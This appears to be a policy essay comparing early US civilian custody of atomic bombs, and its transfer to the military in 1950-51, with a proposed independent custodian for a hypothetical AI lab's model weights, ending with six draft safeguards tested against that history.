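Anyone with access to the storage sites could count warheads. When nine bombs went to Guam in June 1951, the Commission still held the capsules for nearly all the others in a stockpile of 438. If Marlow obtained one usable copy of its newest model, it would have everything the custodian had, possibly without the custodian knowing. The atomic transfers took seventeen years because each order moved a limited number of weapons, but one careless release of weights could end exclusive custody in an afternoon.

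Copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. *Guarding the guardians*, Feaver's standard book on atomic custody, describes a breach in "assertive control", meaning close civilian restriction of the military, between 1950 and 1952, and its resurgence from 1959 to 1962. In those later years Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons already at allied bases. A custodian can't lock a copy it can't find, so a lab's first release matters more than all the later ones, and the custodian must be strictest at the beginning.

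The government owned the atomic bombs from the day it made them, and the Commission began in 1947 with every one in existence. AI labs, by contrast, own their weights, and private firms do most of the development. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to a count that Klyman and Piliero cite. A custodian would therefore have to bargain with owners or pay them, and would probably start with a backup copy or a key. But an owner could sue a custodian that abused its position, whereas the air force could only complain to the president.

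Civil nuclear power may be a better precedent on this point. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, a 2025 article by two policy analysts in The National Interest, praises the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for letting private firms develop nuclear technology under one federal regulator, and concludes that clear national rules help an industry grow. That system also involved a kind of custody, because the government at first kept ownership of the reactor fuel and leased it to power companies. A firm that runs its business on material belonging to a public body is much closer to Marlow's position than a bomber squadron is. The government's ownership didn't last either, but Congress ended it openly, by passing a law in 1964 that allowed private ownership.

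The Commission and the armed forces also answered to the same president, who could settle their dispute in one meeting, and no court would have heard an appeal. A custodian of weights and a private lab have no common superior, so the release clause is less of a threat while the lab is the only party that wants the weights. But a lab has means of persuasion that the air force lacked, such as offering the custodian's best engineers several times their pay, funding election campaigns, or threatening to train its next model abroad. If the Pentagon wanted its own copy of the weights, the president would again be in charge of both sides, and the atomic precedent would apply fully.

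Rivalry between users may help a little in holding a custodian to its rules. In 1950 the air force objected to further storage of bomb parts on aircraft carriers unless its own Strategic Air Command controlled them. Rival labs would similarly complain if a custodian gave one of them special treatment, but would have no reason to if it relaxed the rules for everyone.

The most useful difference between bombs and weights is that the armed forces had to possess a bomb to use it, so every improvement in readiness meant moving weapons closer to the aircraft. Marlow can send requests to a model in someone else's building and get answers in seconds, so a custodian can allow use while refusing possession. The Commission rarely had that choice. The exceptions are users who can't rely on a connection, such as submarine crews and people on closed military networks, and they are likely to press hardest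 for their own copies. Remote use also has a drawback. Unlike storing a bomb, securing a model's weights doesn't prevent misuse, because people can still send the model harmful requests.

### Was the transfer a mistake?

The transfer may have been sound policy, though the history can look like a story of failure. Feaver (2017) calls the central problem of nuclear command the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a Senate committee. To deter an attack, a country must always be able to use its weapons when the president orders it, even after an enemy has struck first. It must also never have an accidental or unauthorised explosion. Measures that help with one tend to harm the other. Separate civilian custody helped with "never", but the military complained that it harmed "always".

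That complaint became stronger with time. In *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, a Department of Defense statement that appears to date from 1953, the acting secretary considered the transfer of all finished weapons necessary for the forces to be ready. By 1960 a Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, and a civilian staff with its own chain of command was one more thing that could go wrong in that time. The military has held almost all the weapons since 1959 without an unauthorised nuclear explosion, though Feaver says there were far too many close calls.

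Command also stayed civilian. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes the president as the only person who can order the use of nuclear weapons. That is the formal rule, but Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use them. CSIS also considers civilian command precarious, because presidents may defer to military experts. Coded locks, called permissive action links, restored much of the assurance that weapons would never be used without authorisation, and required no warheads to be moved. Klyman and Piliero report that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use as well. For model weights, the nearest existing idea is key custody.

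This defence of the transfer applies to weights only as far as they have an equivalent of "always", and at the moment they have very little. No country will launch an attack because Marlow has to wait four hours for a fine-tuning job, so a custodian can be much slower than a nuclear force could. This would change if armed forces came to depend on frontier models for air defence, or for repairing networks during an attack. The argument on which the Commission lost would then apply to the custodian almost as strongly.

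Wellerstein thinks that early civilian custody mattered. He concedes that the Commission didn't keep the stockpile to a reasonable size and couldn't have stopped the military from running amok. But he thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's enthusiasm and to treat the bomb as special. Others in Truman's government shared their distrust, including the budget director, James Webb, who told Lilienthal in 1948 that giving the bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Wellerstein suspects that a more cavalier attitude to atomic strikes could have been disastrous, especially in response to Soviet actions in Europe and Chinese actions in Asia, though nobody can test what would have happened.

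The two readings are compatible if custody matters most while the rules on use are unsettled. In early 1948 the government hadn't settled who could order an atomic attack, and civilian custody partly made up for that. By 1959 presidents had claimed that authority in writing, and locks on the weapons would soon follow. Frontier models are closer to the situation in 1948, since few laws define what a lab's leaders may order a model to do. A custodian might therefore be most valuable in the next few years, and the case for keeping one could weaken once such rules are enforced.

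### Six safeguards tested on 1950 and 1951

The table lists draft rules for Marlow's custodian that address the weak points above. A "working copy" is one the holder can run without the custodian.

| Safeguard | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Change only by statute | No official may order the release of a working copy. Only an Act of Congress can do so, and it must name the model and the recipient. |
| Notice | The custodian hears of any proposed release thirty days before anyone decides, and publishes the proposal. |
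| Cap | At most two organisations may hold working copies of a model, counting its fine-tuned and distilled versions. |
| Own staff | The custodian's employees can run, repair and guard the vault without the lab's help. |
| Separation | Nobody may deploy a new model or chip unless the custodian can withhold a part that it needs to run. |
| Fixed terms | Every release lapses after a year unless Congress renews it. The custodian's heads serve staggered terms, and nobody can dismiss them early over policy. |

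Would these rules have held when Truman transferred 90 training assemblies in June 1950, more assemblies for Britain and Guam that summer, and nine complete bombs in April 1951?

The requirement for a statute would have changed the most, because it is the only one of the six that takes the decision away from the president. It might well have stopped the June transfer, when there was no war to justify a special law. It probably wouldn't have stopped the others. Senator Millard Tydings, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had recommended military custody to Truman in April 1949, and few members of Congress would have wanted to obstruct the armed forces while American soldiers were fighting in Korea. A wartime law might even have transferred the whole stockpile at once. Congress's best later chance to remove the release clause came in 1954, when Holifield and his colleague Melvin Price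 warned that the military would steadily seek more control as atomic weapons came to seem conventional, but Congress kept the clause. A statute would protect weights better, since Congress could let a lab use a model in an emergency without giving it the weights.

Public notice would have failed immediately, because the government wouldn't have announced where it was sending its bombs. When Truman authorised storing bomb parts in French Morocco in January 1952, the plan was to keep this even from the French. Private notice to the Commission would have been practical, though. Truman approved the transfer of the nine bombs on 6 April 1951 and they moved to Guam in late June, about eleven weeks later, so a thirty-day wait would not have delayed the move. Dean would have had his hearing, although Truman might still have approved the transfer. Publishing a proposal to release weights would be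 much less risky, since it wouldn't reveal a target to an enemy.

A cap on the armed forces' share of the stockpile would have held in 1950 and 1951, but only because their requests were small. A cap of one tenth would have allowed them about 30 complete weapons in June 1950 and 43 a year later, far more than the nine they received. The cap would have started to matter under Eisenhower, and by then it would have risen each year as the stockpile grew. For weights, a cap on the number of copies is almost meaningless because each holder can make more. The draft rule therefore counts the organisations that hold them, and allowing a first holder is a much bigger change than adding a second.

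With its own staff, the Commission would have been a more stubborn custodian, and Dean could hardly have called its custody empty. The staff would have been expensive, since each site like Baker needed about 300 technical and administrative workers in addition to the guards. They wouldn't have changed the outcome in the summer of 1950, when the military's case rested on distance and transport aircraft, or in April 1951, when they would have had to obey the president's order. This safeguard matters more for weights, because a custodian's employees who understood the machines could refuse a request from Marlow, and Marlow couldn't turn to a president to overrule them.

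The nuclear capsules were already kept separate from the rest of the bomb, and they stayed separate for almost a year, until Truman released capsules as well. Separation had also made the earlier transfers easier to approve, because each one looked harmless. A separable design therefore protects the custodian only if somebody else has to approve putting the parts together. This is a reason to combine key custody with the statute rule, so that releasing a key needs the same approval as releasing the whole model.

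The commissioners had fixed terms, and Truman couldn't dismiss them over policy, but he didn't need to. That half of the last rule would have made no difference in 1950 or 1951. An expiry date on each release would have required a new decision on the nine bombs in April 1952, but the war was still going on and Congress would almost certainly have renewed the transfer. The first real test would have been in April 1954, after the armistice. An expiry date for weights needs hardware to enforce it, such as an enclave whose key stops working, because a lab with an ordinary copy can ignore the date.

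Strict rules can also drive people to evade them, which Feaver calls the paradox of control. The more tightly senior officials restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find work-arounds, which the officials may not know about or fully understand. He found that reviews of nuclear command uncovered problems with rules and people more often than faults in the equipment. At Marlow, a researcher who has to wait days for every experiment might, with no bad intentions, distil a small model from the custodian's answers and keep it on an office computer. The lab would then have an unregistered model that nobody guards. The custodian therefore has to be quick and generous with routine requests, so that researchers have little reason to avoid it, and reserve delays for the release of weights.
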